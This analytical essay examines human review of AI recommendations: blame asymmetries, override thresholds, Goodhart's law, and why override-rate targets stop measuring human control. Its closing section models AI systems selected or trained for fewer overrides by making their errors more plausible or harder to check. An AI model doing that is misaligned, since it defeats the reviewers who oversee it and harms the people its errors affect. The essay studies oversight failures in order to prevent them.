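When wrong overrides bring four times as much blame as wrong agreements, a reviewer who is 70% sure the AI is wrong still agrees with it. If the effort of overriding is as unwelcome as the blame for wrongly agreeing, the threshold reaches 100%, and even a reviewer who is certain has nothing to gain from overriding. The same is true if nobody ever blames reviewers for agreeing.

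The threshold affects the quality of decisions as well as the number of overrides. Suppose a reviewer judges 1,000 recommendations, and the reviewer's estimates of the chance that the system is wrong are accurate on average. The reviewer puts that chance at 90% in 50 cases, 70% in another 50, 30% in 100 and 5% in the other 800. In total, 150 recommendations are wrong.

| | Threshold 20% | Threshold 50% | Threshold 80% |
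|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Share of overrides that are right | 55% | 80% | 90% |
| Missed errors | 40 | 70 | 105 |
| Wrong decisions in total | 130 | 90 | 110 |

Fear of overriding makes this desk look better, because it has the fewest overrides and its overrides are most often right. But the desk also makes 20 more wrong decisions than it would with a threshold of 50%.

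A 50% threshold for overriding is best only if letting an error through and overriding needlessly do equal harm to the people affected. If letting an error through is ten times as harmful, a reviewer should override when the chance of an error is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. An organization that wants this has to blame reviewers in proportion to the harm, so blaming both mistakes equally would still produce too few overrides.

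Managers sometimes defend heavier blame for overrides by saying that the software is usually right, but this counts its accuracy twice, because a sensible reviewer has already allowed for it in estimating q. A better defense is that many reviewers are overconfident. If reviewers who feel 70% sure are right only 40% of the time, a threshold of 80% stops a lot of bad overrides. Most of the bail judges who did worse than their algorithm might have benefited from a higher threshold. To know whether its own reviewers would benefit, an organization has to compare how sure they were with how often they were right.

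### Why agreeing is often safer

Software usually logs an override under the name of the person who made it, while a reviewer who agrees can point to a recommendation that someone else designed and approved. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) gives examples of both. In New York City, judges have told courtrooms that they released people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for his removal after a defendant released on low bail committed a lethal crime, and critics pointed out that the bail was inconsistent with the risk assessment. A school therapist described the same worry about a tool that flags people at high risk: "you're just going to let them go?"

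Managers can add to the asymmetry, as naviHealth did when it disciplined case managers over stays that ran past the software's forecast. It can also arise without any manager intending it, because reviewers are blamed only for mistakes that somebody finds, and some mistakes are much easier to find than others. Suppose that either mistake brings a blame of 10 if found, but that one in ten wrong agreements is found, compared with half of wrong overrides. The expected blame is then 1 for agreeing wrongly and 5 for overriding wrongly, which puts the threshold at 83%. Insurance reviewers are in roughly this position when few patients appeal, because the wrong denials they agreed to then rarely come to light.

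### Reasons for rejecting but not for accepting

Forms can also make it more work to reject a recommendation than to accept it. A well-known recent example is Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), a tool at the UK Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration. It searches the department's records and recommends people for particular actions, and an official accepts each recommendation, rejects it or puts it on hold. The campaign group Privacy International spent a year obtaining documents about IPIC through freedom of information requests. Its *Automating the hostile environment* reports that officials must give an explanation when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one. The group asks what would stop officials from rubber-stamping recommendations when they already face demanding targets and backlogs. According to a Guardian account relayed by EIN, an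 immigration law website, rejecting takes both a written explanation and ticked boxes.

The Home Office's own *IPIC* user guide (November 2023) sets somewhat milder requirements. An official accepts by selecting "accept" and then "confirm". To reject, the official must tick at least one reason on a list. Only an official who ticks "reason not listed" has to write an explanation, although the guide describes written detail as "desirable" in every case. Putting a case on hold also requires a reason. Rejecting therefore takes more work than accepting, but in most cases the only extra requirement is to tick a reason.

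A tick takes seconds, so k is small. Its effect on O could be larger, because only a rejection leaves a stated reason that a supervisor can later dispute. But accepting also creates work. The guide includes a reminder for officials who accept a recommendation to book the action in a separate casework system. An official who wants to get through the list might find rejecting quicker overall.

Privacy International also objects that officials have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance, and presents this as another push toward accepting. It could have the opposite effect. Rejecting carries less risk when an official has longer to reverse a mistake, which lowers O, and a cautious official might accept less readily because there is less time to undo a mistaken acceptance.

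The Home Office denies that it pushes staff to agree. It told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator for data protection and freedom of information: "There are no targets on levels of accept and rejects." It added that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations, and that accepting one does not by itself trigger any action. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) accepted the department's description of IPIC as a tool that only makes recommendations. But the ICO was deciding whether the department could withhold documents, so it did not need to test how carefully officials review the recommendations.

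There is little evidence about what officials do. In a statement supporting Privacy International's complaint to the regulator, representatives of people affected by the tool say that officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving reasons. The form would produce the same record whether an official had studied the case closely or never opened it. Asking officials to give reasons when they agree as well would remove this ambiguity but take more time.

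### A model of people who fear departing from advice

The Home Office form adds a small burden to every rejection. Economists have also studied a burden that arises only when departing from the recommendation turns out badly. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) presents a mathematical model of a person who chooses between a safe action, such as jailing a defendant, and a risky one, such as releasing him. An algorithm recommends one of the two. The person suffers a loss from any mistake, and a larger one if the algorithm had recommended the other action.

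The resulting threshold is the same as the one above with k set to zero. McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons the extra loss might exist. An institution may audit or criticize people who depart from its recommendations. People also tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, and they may measure both from the recommended action. In that case, a reviewer can have a blame asymmetry without fearing anyone else's reaction.

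Their simplest example shows how much this can matter. Each case has two numbers between 0 and 1, drawn at random. The person sees one and the algorithm sees the other, and the risky action ends badly if they add up to 1 or more. The algorithm recommends the safe action whenever its own number is above one half. If both mistakes do equal harm, the formulas give these results:

| | Safe recommendations overridden | Wrong decisions |
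|---|---|---|
| Person decides without advice | – | 25% |
| Advice, equal blame | 25% | 12.5% |
| Advice, four times the blame for wrongly overriding a safe recommendation | 10% | 14.75% |
| Advice, person never overrides a safe recommendation | 0% | 18.75% |

Fourfold blame cuts these overrides by more than half but raises the share of wrong decisions only modestly, because people first give up the overrides they are least sure about, many of which would have been mistakes. Advice still helps in every row of the table. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in other settings, giving any recommendation can lead to worse decisions than giving none, because the fear of contradicting it suppresses more information than the recommendation adds.

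Blame matters little to people who are certain, because they have no extra loss to fear from being wrong. It matters most in uncertain cases, where people can end up deciding mainly on whether they would be agreeing with the algorithm. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore suggest that designers have the algorithm make fewer recommendations if people are afraid to reject them, and none when it is unsure.

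In this model, pressure to agree can never improve decisions, because the person estimates every probability correctly. Overconfident reviewers misjudge some probabilities, so some extra pressure could improve their decisions. The model is better evidence about which cases blame affects than about whether a real office would be better off without blame.

### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

A change in Kentucky law made it possible to separate the effect of blame from the effect of information. After an arrest there, a court officer phoned a judge, described the case and could mention whether a scoring system rated the defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. The judge set bail within a few minutes. From June 8, 2011, state law recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, which Albright calls lenient bail. The law made no recommendation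 for high-risk defendants, and the scoring didn't change.

A judge who already knew the risk level learned nothing new about the defendant from the recommendation, so if judges used recommendations only as information, their decisions should have stayed the same. Albright examined about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, using the high-risk cases for comparison, and found that lenient bail became 50% more common among low-risk and moderate-risk defendants.

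That figure overstates the effect of the recommendation alone, because the law also required officers to mention the risk level, which had been optional. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the risk level in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the other cases, she concluded that the recommendation increased lenient bail by 30% to 40% for defendants close to the line between moderate and high risk. She also found that lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with misdemeanors who had no risk factors, such as earlier convictions or missed hearings, even though judges hardly needed a score to see that these people were low-risk.

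Effort doesn't explain much of this, because a judge could reject the recommendation by giving the officer a reason over the phone, and "flight risk" was enough. Albright thinks the law made leniency safer for judges, because the legislature would share the blame if a released defendant committed a crime. In the threshold formula, that would mean the recommendation lowered A. Her results fit this explanation, but the data record bail decisions, not what judges feared. Some judges may simply have thought they should follow the legislature's wishes.

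Immigration detention in the United States is a weaker parallel. Albright cites Hausman (2024), which found that release rates at Immigration and Customs Enforcement fell by 50% after the agency's tool stopped recommending release. The tool's predictions changed at the same time, so the study can't separate the effect of the new information from the effect of officers losing protection against blame.

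Kentucky judges still rejected many recommendations. Before the law, 32% of all defendants received lenient bail, and 90% of defendants were low-risk or moderate-risk. If low-risk and moderate-risk defendants had received lenient bail at about the average rate, a 50% increase would have raised their rate to roughly half, so judges would still have overridden about half of the new recommendations. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms of this kind in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration, and that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the tools. The brief doesn't contradict the increase in lenient bail, because incarceration is a different outcome from the initial bail decision, but it does show that the recommendations gave judges limited cover.

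Judges had a good reason to keep overriding recommendations to release. Everybody could see the mistake if they released someone who then committed a crime, but nobody could find out if they detained someone who would have behaved well. Rejecting a recommendation to release therefore carried almost no risk of blame, and the recommendation made releasing someone only somewhat safer than before. Rejecting a recommendation to detain, however, exposed the judge to visible failure. This is consistent with Angelova and colleagues' finding that judges followed recommendations to detain much more often just before an election.

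Whether blame discourages or encourages overrides depends on whether mistaken overrides are easier or harder to notice than mistaken agreement, so the same judge could agree too often with one kind of recommendation and too rarely with another.

### The moral crumple zone

Reviewers who agree with an AI system are sometimes still blamed for a failure that began with the system. *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column in The Straits Times, quotes Madeleine Clare Elish, an academic who in 2019 called this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples to absorb the force of a crash, Elish wrote, a person in a complex automated system may end up absorbing the moral and legal responsibility when the whole system malfunctions, whether or not anyone intended it.

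A reviewer who expects this has a reason to override more. If agreeing with a wrong recommendation brings four times as much blame as overriding a correct one, the threshold for overriding falls to a 20% chance of error. A reviewer who sees a 30% chance of error then overrides, and is wrong seven times in ten. At the hypothetical desk of 1,000 cases, this reviewer caught the most errors but also made the most wrong decisions. A threshold that low makes sense only if missed errors do much more harm than needless overrides.

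The crumple zone lowers the threshold below 50% only if the reviewer would get less blame for a mistaken override than for a mistaken agreement. Some organizations blame the person at the end of the process for any bad result, whatever that person chose, so A and O rise together. With equal blame of 10 and effort of 4, the threshold is 70%. If blame for both mistakes rises to 40, the threshold falls to 55%, because effort matters less relative to blame. Heavier blame can therefore make reviewers more willing to contest a recommendation without making them override carelessly, though it may be very unfair to them.

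The Straits Times reports that Amazon now requires senior software engineers to approve changes that junior and mid-level colleagues make with the help of AI. The approval carries the senior engineer's name, so here too a faulty change can be traced to the person who agreed to it. Blocking a sound change causes a delay that customers never see, so the arrangement favors blocking unless managers hold delays against the engineers.

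Blame can't help a reviewer who never suspects a problem. In an experiment at Volvo Cars that the column describes, almost 30% of people let a partly automated car drive straight into an object, even though they had every reason to prevent a crash. A lower threshold for overriding matters only when a person already has some doubt, so holding people responsible is a poor substitute for giving them time and information.

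Fear of blame can make reviewers agree too often or override too often, depending mostly on facts about the job that an organization can check. They agree too often when the log names only those who override, the system's owner defends its recommendations, and people harmed by a wrong agreement can't easily prove it or complain. Insurance denials and recommendations to detain often meet these conditions. Reviewers override too often when they must sign for the result, a missed error causes public damage, and a needless override goes unnoticed, as with recommendations to release someone.

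### A citation or a failed delivery

Some workers face blame whether they override a system or follow it. Diana Enriquez, a sociologist who has studied automated work at Amazon and Uber, describes such a case in an essay for Tech Policy Press, *In Weak Job Market, Middle Managers Increasingly Forced to Feign AI Success* (Enriquez, 2026). In an employee chat in 2019, an Amazon driver posted a route that had no way in or out. He could leave the route to deliver the package and automatically get a citation on file, or he could follow it, drive in circles for five hours and never deliver. Other drivers replied with nearly a hundred similar problems over the next week.

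This driver knew that the instructions were wrong, so q was practically 1. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, someone that certain always overrides, because the extra loss applies only to overrides that turn out to be mistakes. The driver's citation was automatic, so he would get it even if leaving the route was right, and it therefore belongs in k rather than O. With q at 1, the driver should leave the route only if failing to deliver would be worse for him than the citation.

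Suppose the driver's penalty is 5 for the citation and 3 for a failed delivery. The threshold for leaving the route is above 100%, so he is better off circling however obvious the mistake is. If the penalty for a failed delivery is 8, he is better off leaving the route and taking the citation when the mistake is obvious. The company wants the package delivered in both cases, but its penalties lead him to deliver it only in the second. The citation still counts against him afterwards, although he did what the company needed.

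The story comes from a single post that Enriquez retells years later. It doesn't show how often drivers received citations, whether they could contest them or how Amazon treated failed deliveries. There may also have been good reasons for a rule against leaving the route, since drivers who choose their own way can get lost, speed or take long breaks. Someone could cancel the citation whenever the route proved impossible and still keep the benefits of the rule.

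Workers can also hide an override. Enriquez interviewed 50 middle managers over eight months, starting in spring 2025. She describes managers who wrote an error-free draft themselves and passed it off as the work of an AI tool that had failed to produce anything coherent. They had rejected the tool's output completely, but their bosses would have counted the draft as a success for the tool. Her interviews can't show how common this is, but it is predictable where managers expect blame for not using the AI and can do the work themselves without anyone noticing.

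Counting overrides against reviewers works like the driver's citation. Every override adds one to the count, right or wrong, so the penalty raises k for both. A reviewer who is sure of an error can escape blame for mistaken overrides by being right, but a correct override still counts against them.

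## Why the rate stops measuring control once it is a target

A penalty on every override changes both what reviewers do and what anyone can learn from the override rate. Auditors watch the rate partly to find out whether people still control a system, meaning that reviewers would notice and stop a serious error. The rate was never a good measure of this, because it mixes the software's error rate with the reviewers' skill, but it does tend to move when the software or the reviewers change. Once reviewers have to keep it at a set level, it may no longer reflect those changes.

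### Monetary targets, police statistics and exam grades

Economists and social scientists noticed this problem in other measures decades ago. In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each country tended to target the measure of money that had tracked incomes most steadily. In an account reposted online as *Goodhart's law* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart recalls that many of these relationships between money and incomes had broken down by 1975. The breakdown seemed worst for whichever measure a country had targeted. At a conference in Sydney that year, he remarked that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

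Goodhart meant his law as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, so it is poor evidence that every target fails. He also points out that authorities who set a target want to show that they met it, and may overlook manipulation by the people they regulate. An operations director who has promised the board a 5% override rate has the same reason not to ask how the staff achieved it.

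The American social scientist Donald Campbell argued in *Assessing the impact of planned social change* (1979) that the more weight a number has in public decisions, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the work it is supposed to monitor. One of his examples is the clearance rate, the share of crimes that the police solve. Officers under pressure to raise it could leave a complaint unrecorded until they had solved it. Campbell also cited research in which a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, including some he probably hadn't committed. Each confession raised the clearance rate, whether or not it was true. Campbell described this evidence as mostly anecdotal, though he took it seriously.

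The usual wording of Goodhart's law came later. Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, wrote that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about audits of British universities in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), credited Hoskin and rephrased the law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the 2.1, an upper second-class degree. The more a 2.1 is expected, the less it distinguishes one student from another. Similarly, if all the reviewers at a company must keep their override rates under 5% and all of them report 4.8%, the rate can't identify the one who has stopped reading the cases.

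### Four ways a target breaks the link

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that people often treat as one. In all four, pressure on a measure weakens its relationship to the goal it stands in for. With override rates, the goal is good decisions, which managers hope a low rate indicates.

The regressional variant arises because any imperfect measure is partly noise, so selecting the best scores also selects people who were lucky. Suppose 50 equally good reviewers each see 200 recommendations in a quarter and override 10% of them on average. By chance alone, the lowest rate among them will be around 5% or 6% and the highest around 15%. If the company gives the lowest overrider a bonus and sends the highest for retraining, both will probably be near 10% the next quarter, and the retraining will seem to have worked. Manheim and Garrabrant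 call this the most fundamental of the four variants because no inexact measure can avoid it.

The extremal variant appears when someone pushes a measure beyond the range in which it used to work. A company might find that desks with a 6% override rate make fewer mistakes than desks with 14%, because their software is better and needs less correction. If the company then sets a target of 1%, and reviewers reach it only by no longer opening the files, the old relationship doesn't apply. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to wind speed, which changes with height in one way near the ground and in another way higher up.

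A causal failure occurs when a manager changes the measure directly instead of changing what used to determine it. Accurate software leads to both good decisions and few overrides, so the two go together. A manager who hides the override button behind two extra screens will also get few overrides, but the software will be no more accurate.

The adversarial variant needs a second party with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate it with a possibly untrue story about colonial India, in which the British paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Similarly, a reviewer whose bonus depends on a low override rate can edit a case until the software recommends what the reviewer wanted, then accept the recommendation.

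The mechanisms often occur together. naviHealth's 1% goal had both the regressional problem, because many of the results would have been due to chance, and the adversarial one, because case managers had a reason to stop asking for extra days.

### How one rate can hide three different desks

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise, provides a way to calculate what a ceiling on the override rate hides. In the model, every recommendation arouses some suspicion in the reviewer, expressed as a single score. Correct recommendations mostly look fine, but a few look odd for innocent reasons, so their scores form a bell curve around a low average. The scores of wrong recommendations form a bell curve of the same width around a higher average.

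The distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is the reviewer's sensitivity, written d′. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 can't tell correct recommendations from wrong ones. If a reviewer with a d′ of 2 sees one correct and one wrong recommendation, the wrong one looks more suspicious 92% of the time. With a d′ of 1, it does so 76% of the time.

The curves overlap, so no reviewer with these abilities can catch every error without also rejecting some correct recommendations. The reviewer has to pick a level of suspicion above which to override, and that level is the override threshold.

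Suppose reviewers with a d′ of 2 see 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and set their threshold 1.5 standard deviations above the average for correct recommendations. They override about 6.7% of the correct recommendations, or 60 of the 900. The threshold is half a standard deviation below the average for wrong recommendations, so they also override 69 of the 100 wrong ones. In total they make 129 overrides, a rate of 12.9%.

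Now suppose a manager caps the override rate at 5%. To get down to 50 overrides, the reviewers must raise their threshold to about 2.27. They then catch 39 errors and reject 11 correct recommendations. The table compares this desk with one where the software's errors have doubled and one where the reviewers are less able to spot errors, perhaps because they are new or tired. In all three cases, reviewers without a cap use a threshold of 1.5.

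| Out of 1,000 recommendations | Override rate | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct ones overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 errors, d′ of 2, no ceiling | 12.9% | 69 | 31 | 60 |
| 100 errors, d′ of 2, 5% ceiling | 5% | 39 | 61 | 11 |
| 200 errors, d′ of 2, no ceiling | 19.2% | 138 | 62 | 53 |
| 200 errors, d′ of 2, 5% ceiling | 5% | 47 | 153 | 3 |
| 100 errors, d′ of 1, no ceiling | 9.1% | 31 | 69 | 60 |
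| 100 errors, d′ of 1, 5% ceiling | 5% | 20 | 80 | 30 |

Without a ceiling, the override rate rises from 12.9% to 19.2% when the errors double, which would give a manager good reason to investigate the software. With the ceiling, the rate stays at 5% while the number of missed errors rises from 61 to 153. The rate would also be 5% if the reviewers' sensitivity had fallen by half.

The ceiling also makes reviewers most reluctant to override when the software is at its worst. Before the ceiling, they override a recommendation once it has a 23% chance of being wrong, but under the ceiling they wait until the chance is 58%. When the errors double, many more recommendations look suspicious, and reviewers can stay within their 50 overrides only by raising the threshold to about 2.72. They then override a recommendation only if they are at least 89% sure that it is wrong.

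In the ordinary month, the ceiling reduces the number of wrong decisions from about 91 to about 71, because these reviewers were overriding too readily. This is an improvement unless a missed error is more than about 1.7 times as harmful as a needless override. In the month when errors double, the ceiling raises the number of wrong decisions from about 115 to about 155, which is worse even if both mistakes are equally harmful. A manager who tested the ceiling in an ordinary month could therefore find that it worked and then be unable to tell from the rate when it stopped working.

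The override rate is also hard to interpret without a ceiling. When reviewers' sensitivity (d′) falls to 1, the rate drops from 12.9% to 9.1%, which a manager could easily mistake for an improvement in the software. Reviewers with a d′ of 2 would produce the same 9.1% if the software's error rate had fallen to about 4%. But without a ceiling the rate at least changes, and someone can then look into why.

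This example also relies on the assumption of the ceiling's defenders that reviewers give up their weakest overrides first, which requires them to compare cases across the whole month. If they dropped overrides at random, they would catch 27 errors in the ordinary month instead of 39. They would also catch about 27 if they overrode as usual until they reached the ceiling of 50, about 39% of the way through the month, and agreed with everything after that.

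Better software alone also couldn't meet the 5% target in the example. Even if the software made no errors, reviewers with a threshold of 1.5 would still override 6.7% of its recommendations, so the rate could fall to 5% only if they became less suspicious. That may be sensible with flawless software, but the rate can't show whether the software deserves less suspicion.

Reviewers' suspicion doesn't really follow a bell curve, and a reviewer may be good at spotting one kind of error and bad at spotting another. Different assumptions would give different counts of missed errors, but if reviewers always meet the override ceiling, the reported rate will be the same under any of them.

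### Meeting a target without better decisions

The calculation assumes that reviewers meet the ceiling honestly, by agreeing with the AI more often, but they and their managers have other options. In the ordinary month, the desk has 129 overrides and needs to report an override rate of no more than 5%.

| What people do | What the log shows | What happens to decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Agree more often | 50 overrides of 1,000 (5%) | Reviewers catch 39 errors instead of 69 |
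| Record 79 overrides as "edits" or "clarifications" | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | Nothing changes |
| Change the inputs in 79 cases until the software gives the answer they want | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | Nothing changes at first, but the records are now false |
| Pass 84 disputed cases to a specialist and leave them out of the count | 45 of 916 (4.9%) | It depends on the specialist |
| Send reviewers another 1,580 easy cases that nobody would dispute | 129 of 2,580 (5%) | Nothing changes, but reviewers have less time for each case |

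People can relabel overrides without lying, because definitions of an override are often loose. The log at the Seoul hospital missed many overrides because its definition was loose, and a hospital with a target would have little reason to start counting such overrides.

Changing the inputs is the most damaging way to avoid an override for anyone who later relies on the records. Suppose a benefits officer believes the software has wrongly refused a claim, and lowers the figure for the claimant's savings until the software approves it. The claimant gets the money, perhaps rightly, but the log shows a correct recommendation and an officer who agreed with it. If developers use the log to measure the software's accuracy, they will count one of its errors as a success. The log looks the same when an officer corrects a figure that was wrong, so an auditor has to check the original documents to find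 out which happened.

Passing hard cases to a specialist may improve decisions, since the specialist probably knows more. But the desk's override rate falls once the hard cases are gone, so it can't be compared with earlier rates, and a manager may credit the reviewers or the software for the drop.

Managers can change the rate even if reviewers judge claims as before. The hypothetical insurer, for example, could halve its override rate by sending its easy claims back for review. Goodhart identified this problem with authorities that have to show success. The people who define the count often want a good number.

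Some Allegheny screeners said they sometimes went along with the tool against their own judgment, which is direct evidence that reviewers agree more under pressure. The evidence for other ways of meeting an override target comes mostly from different kinds of targets, such as the police clearance rates that Campbell described. These methods are easy to use at most review desks, but that doesn't show how common they are.

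### Self-driving cars in California

Companies that test self-driving cars in California have had to report their disengagements, the occasions when a car left automated mode, for example because the safety driver took the wheel. These reports are one of the most public counts of people taking over from a machine. A driver's takeover is an override, and anyone can divide the takeovers by the miles driven and rank companies by the resulting rate.

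The ranking depends heavily on which miles count. California's Department of Motor Vehicles explains in *Autonomous vehicle permit holders in California logged more than 9 million test miles* that companies don't have to report disengagements for cars operating under a deployment permit, which lets them go beyond testing. The figures also leave out simulated driving. If a company drives 1 million test miles with 50 takeovers, its rate is one per 20,000 miles. If it then moves its easiest 800,000 miles, which had only 10 takeovers, to a deployment permit, the remaining 200,000 miles have 40 takeovers, or one per 5,000. The company's reported rate is now four times higher, even though its cars and roads are the same, because the miles that became good enough for deployment no longer count.

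A self-driving car company could also lower its takeovers per mile by driving on quieter roads, or by telling its safety drivers to wait longer before taking over. Waiting longer would be dangerous, because the driver is there to prevent crashes. Nobody can tell from the published totals whether any company has done either. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) cites a 2018 report by Fraade-Blanar and colleagues that asked for measures of self-driving cars to be "valid, feasible, reliable, and non-manipulatable". Takeovers per mile are feasible to collect, but a company can manipulate them in many ways.

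The DMV itself proposed replacing the disengagement reports with measures that it said would give "a more precise picture of safety-relevant events", such as the notices police officers issue when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Officers decide whether to issue these notices, so a company can't improve the number of notices by giving its safety drivers new instructions.

On April 28, 2026, the department adopted a broad set of new rules, announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A background paper for a California Assembly (2026) hearing in June called them the most significant update since the state first permitted driverless testing in 2018. According to the trucking publication CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*, companies must now report system failures, hard braking and stuck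 vehicles, in addition to collisions. This fits the plan to move away from disengagements, but the new duties alone don't show that companies can stop reporting them.

These new figures have weaknesses too. Hard braking can be the right response to a child running into the road, and a company that wanted fewer hard-braking events could program its cars to brake more gently. But a regulator with several figures can notice when one improves while the others don't.

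### Limits on overrides in juvenile detention

Many US counties score arrested teenagers to help decide whether to hold them until a court hearing, and intake staff can override the score. Counties have good reason to want few overrides, because the score is meant to keep low-risk teenagers out of detention and can't do that if staff routinely ignore it. But a limit on overrides can make the override rate misleading, because counties also write rules that determine the outcome of some cases regardless of the score.

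Suppose a county scores 400 teenagers a year, and the score recommends detention for 100 and release for 300. Staff override it 80 times, a rate of 20%. They detain 70 teenagers recommended for release and release 10 recommended for detention, so the county detains 160 in total. The county then sets a limit of 15%. To meet it, officials adopt a rule that staff must detain anyone who has missed a court date, whatever the score.

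The rule covers 30 of the 70 teenagers whom staff were already detaining against the score, and those cases no longer count as overrides because staff have no choice in them. It also covers 15 teenagers with low scores whom staff used to release. The county now has 50 overrides among the 355 cases where staff still decide, a rate of 14%, which meets its limit. But in this example it detains 175 teenagers instead of 160, and the additional 15 are low-risk teenagers, whom the limit was supposed to protect.

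A county that met the limit by reviewing its overrides with staff and dropping the ones they couldn't justify could report the same 14% while detaining fewer teenagers. To tell the two counties apart, someone would have to look at who was detained and why.

### When the rate can survive being a target

The argument that an override rate stops measuring control once it becomes a target holds only if reviewers have some discretion, they face consequences for missing the target, and managers see little besides the rate.

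Some reviewers have almost no discretion, so a target can't change their override rate much. For example, if staff may override only when two official documents disagree, and software checks for the disagreement, a target is pointless because meeting it depends on which cases arrive. Most reviews of AI recommendations leave far more room for judgment, which is why organizations use human reviewers.

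Staff can feel pressure from a target without formal penalties, as the Allegheny workers did without knowing of any official limit. Managers can also be misled without putting any pressure on staff. An earlier version of Manheim's paper *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2020) describes surrogation, in which managers forget that a measure is an imperfect stand-in for the goal and start to treat it as the goal itself. A manager who does this may cut review hours when the rate falls, even though nobody changed a decision to please them. The rate is still as informative as before, but the manager has stopped asking what it means.

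The most important factor is probably whether managers see anything besides the override rate. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) models a similar problem in scientific publishing. In the model, referees sometimes check a paper's claims thoroughly and otherwise judge it by how it looks. Authors divide their effort between getting the science right and making the paper look good. The less often referees check, the more authors gain from working on appearances, and if checks are rare enough, an author does best by putting no effort into the science.

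Whether authors favor appearance over quality depends on how often referees check and how well appearances are rewarded, not on the current reliability of the scores. A journal with an excellent record can therefore already be giving authors the wrong incentives. The same reasoning suggests that if an override rate tracked good decisions last year, that is weak evidence that it still does after becoming a target.

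You and colleagues also calculate the correlation between scores and true quality. If the variance of misleading impressions is four times that of true quality, the correlation is 0.45 with no checks and 0.71 when referees check half the papers. The second figure is probably too high, because the formula treats every score as a blend of a thorough check and an impression, whereas the paper describes referees checking some papers and not others. In that case, the correlation is 0.58, which is still higher than with no checks. The paper models authors and referees and has no data on reviewers of AI systems, so it supports only the general point that a measure keeps more of its meaning when someone regularly examines the work behind it.

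The size of the gap between the override rate and the quality of decisions also matters. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure as the goal plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancies are normally distributed, very large ones are extremely rare and Goodhart's law is very weak. But if huge discrepancies are common enough, people with the highest scores can have worse results than people with somewhat lower ones.

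A few desks with misleading override rates can make the rate a bad target, even if it is a useful measure at most desks. Suppose a company has 100 review desks. At 95 of them, people review the AI's decisions properly and override between 6% and 14%, with the lower rates mostly at desks with better software. At the other five, people accept almost everything, so the rate is close to zero. Across most of the company, a lower rate is a fair sign that the AI is making better decisions. But if the company gives an award to the five desks with the lowest rates, it will reward the five that have stopped reviewing.

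Many targets work, so a critic of override targets has to explain why these would be different. The American Interest's *The Costs of Accountability* (2015), though hostile to the culture of measurement, concedes that decisions based on standardized measurement are often better than judgments from personal experience. Manheim credits measurement with improvements in business, medicine and education. In the hiring study, for example, workers stayed longer after the firms began to use a standardized test.

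The best override rate changes with the software's error rate. A hospital may cheat to meet a waiting-time target, but patients do want shorter waits every year. A ceiling on the override rate, by contrast, can be right only while the error rate stays near the level the manager had in mind. A manager who knew the current error rate would have less need of the override rate.

Manheim also warns that organizations choose measures because the data are easy to get. Overrides are much easier to count than errors, and managers may use the override rate as a target more for that reason than because they believe it is the right one.

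A loose override target does the least harm to the rate as a measure. With a ceiling of 25%, the reviewers with a d′ of 2 could work as they did before, overriding 12.9% of recommendations in an ordinary month and 19.2% when the errors doubled, so the rate would still work as a warning. But the ceiling would restrain only those reviewers who override far too much. It would start to affect the reviewers with a d′ of 2 when about 29% of the software's recommendations were wrong, and the rate would then stay at 25% however much worse the software became.

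## When the AI system is optimized to be overridden less

Reviewers and managers can meet an override target without changing the software, but developers can meet one by changing it. Developers may choose the version of a system whose output people reject least often. They may also train the system on each acceptance and rejection, so that the next version produces more of what people accept.

Suppose a company is choosing between two versions of its software. Reviewers wrongly override 2% of correct recommendations from either version. Version X is wrong 10% of the time, and reviewers catch 80% of its errors. Version Y is wrong 12% of the time, but its errors look more plausible and reviewers catch only 40% of them.

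| Out of 10,000 recommendations | Version X | Version Y |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Wrong ones that reviewers override | 800 | 480 |
| Correct ones that reviewers override | 180 | 176 |
| Override rate | 9.8% | 6.6% |
| Uncaught errors | 200 (2%) | 720 (7.2%) |

A company that picks the version with fewer overrides will pick Y, even though Y makes more errors and 3.6 times as many get past reviewers. Y would have fewer overrides as long as reviewers caught less than 67% of its errors. A careful trial with real users wouldn't prevent this choice if the company judged the trial by the override rate.

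### Four routes to fewer overrides

Developers can reduce overrides by making output more correct, more convincing or harder to check, or by giving people fewer chances to object. Each of these changes would bring version X's override rate down to about Y's.

| Change to version X | Overrides per 100 outputs | Uncaught errors per 100 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8 | 2.0 |
| Error rate falls from 10% to 5.9% | 6.6 | 1.2 |
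| Errors look more plausible, and the catch rate falls from 80% to 48% | 6.6 | 5.2 |
| Output takes so long to check that reviewers approve a third of it unread | 6.5 | 4.7 |
| A third of the output takes effect without review | 6.5 | 4.7 |

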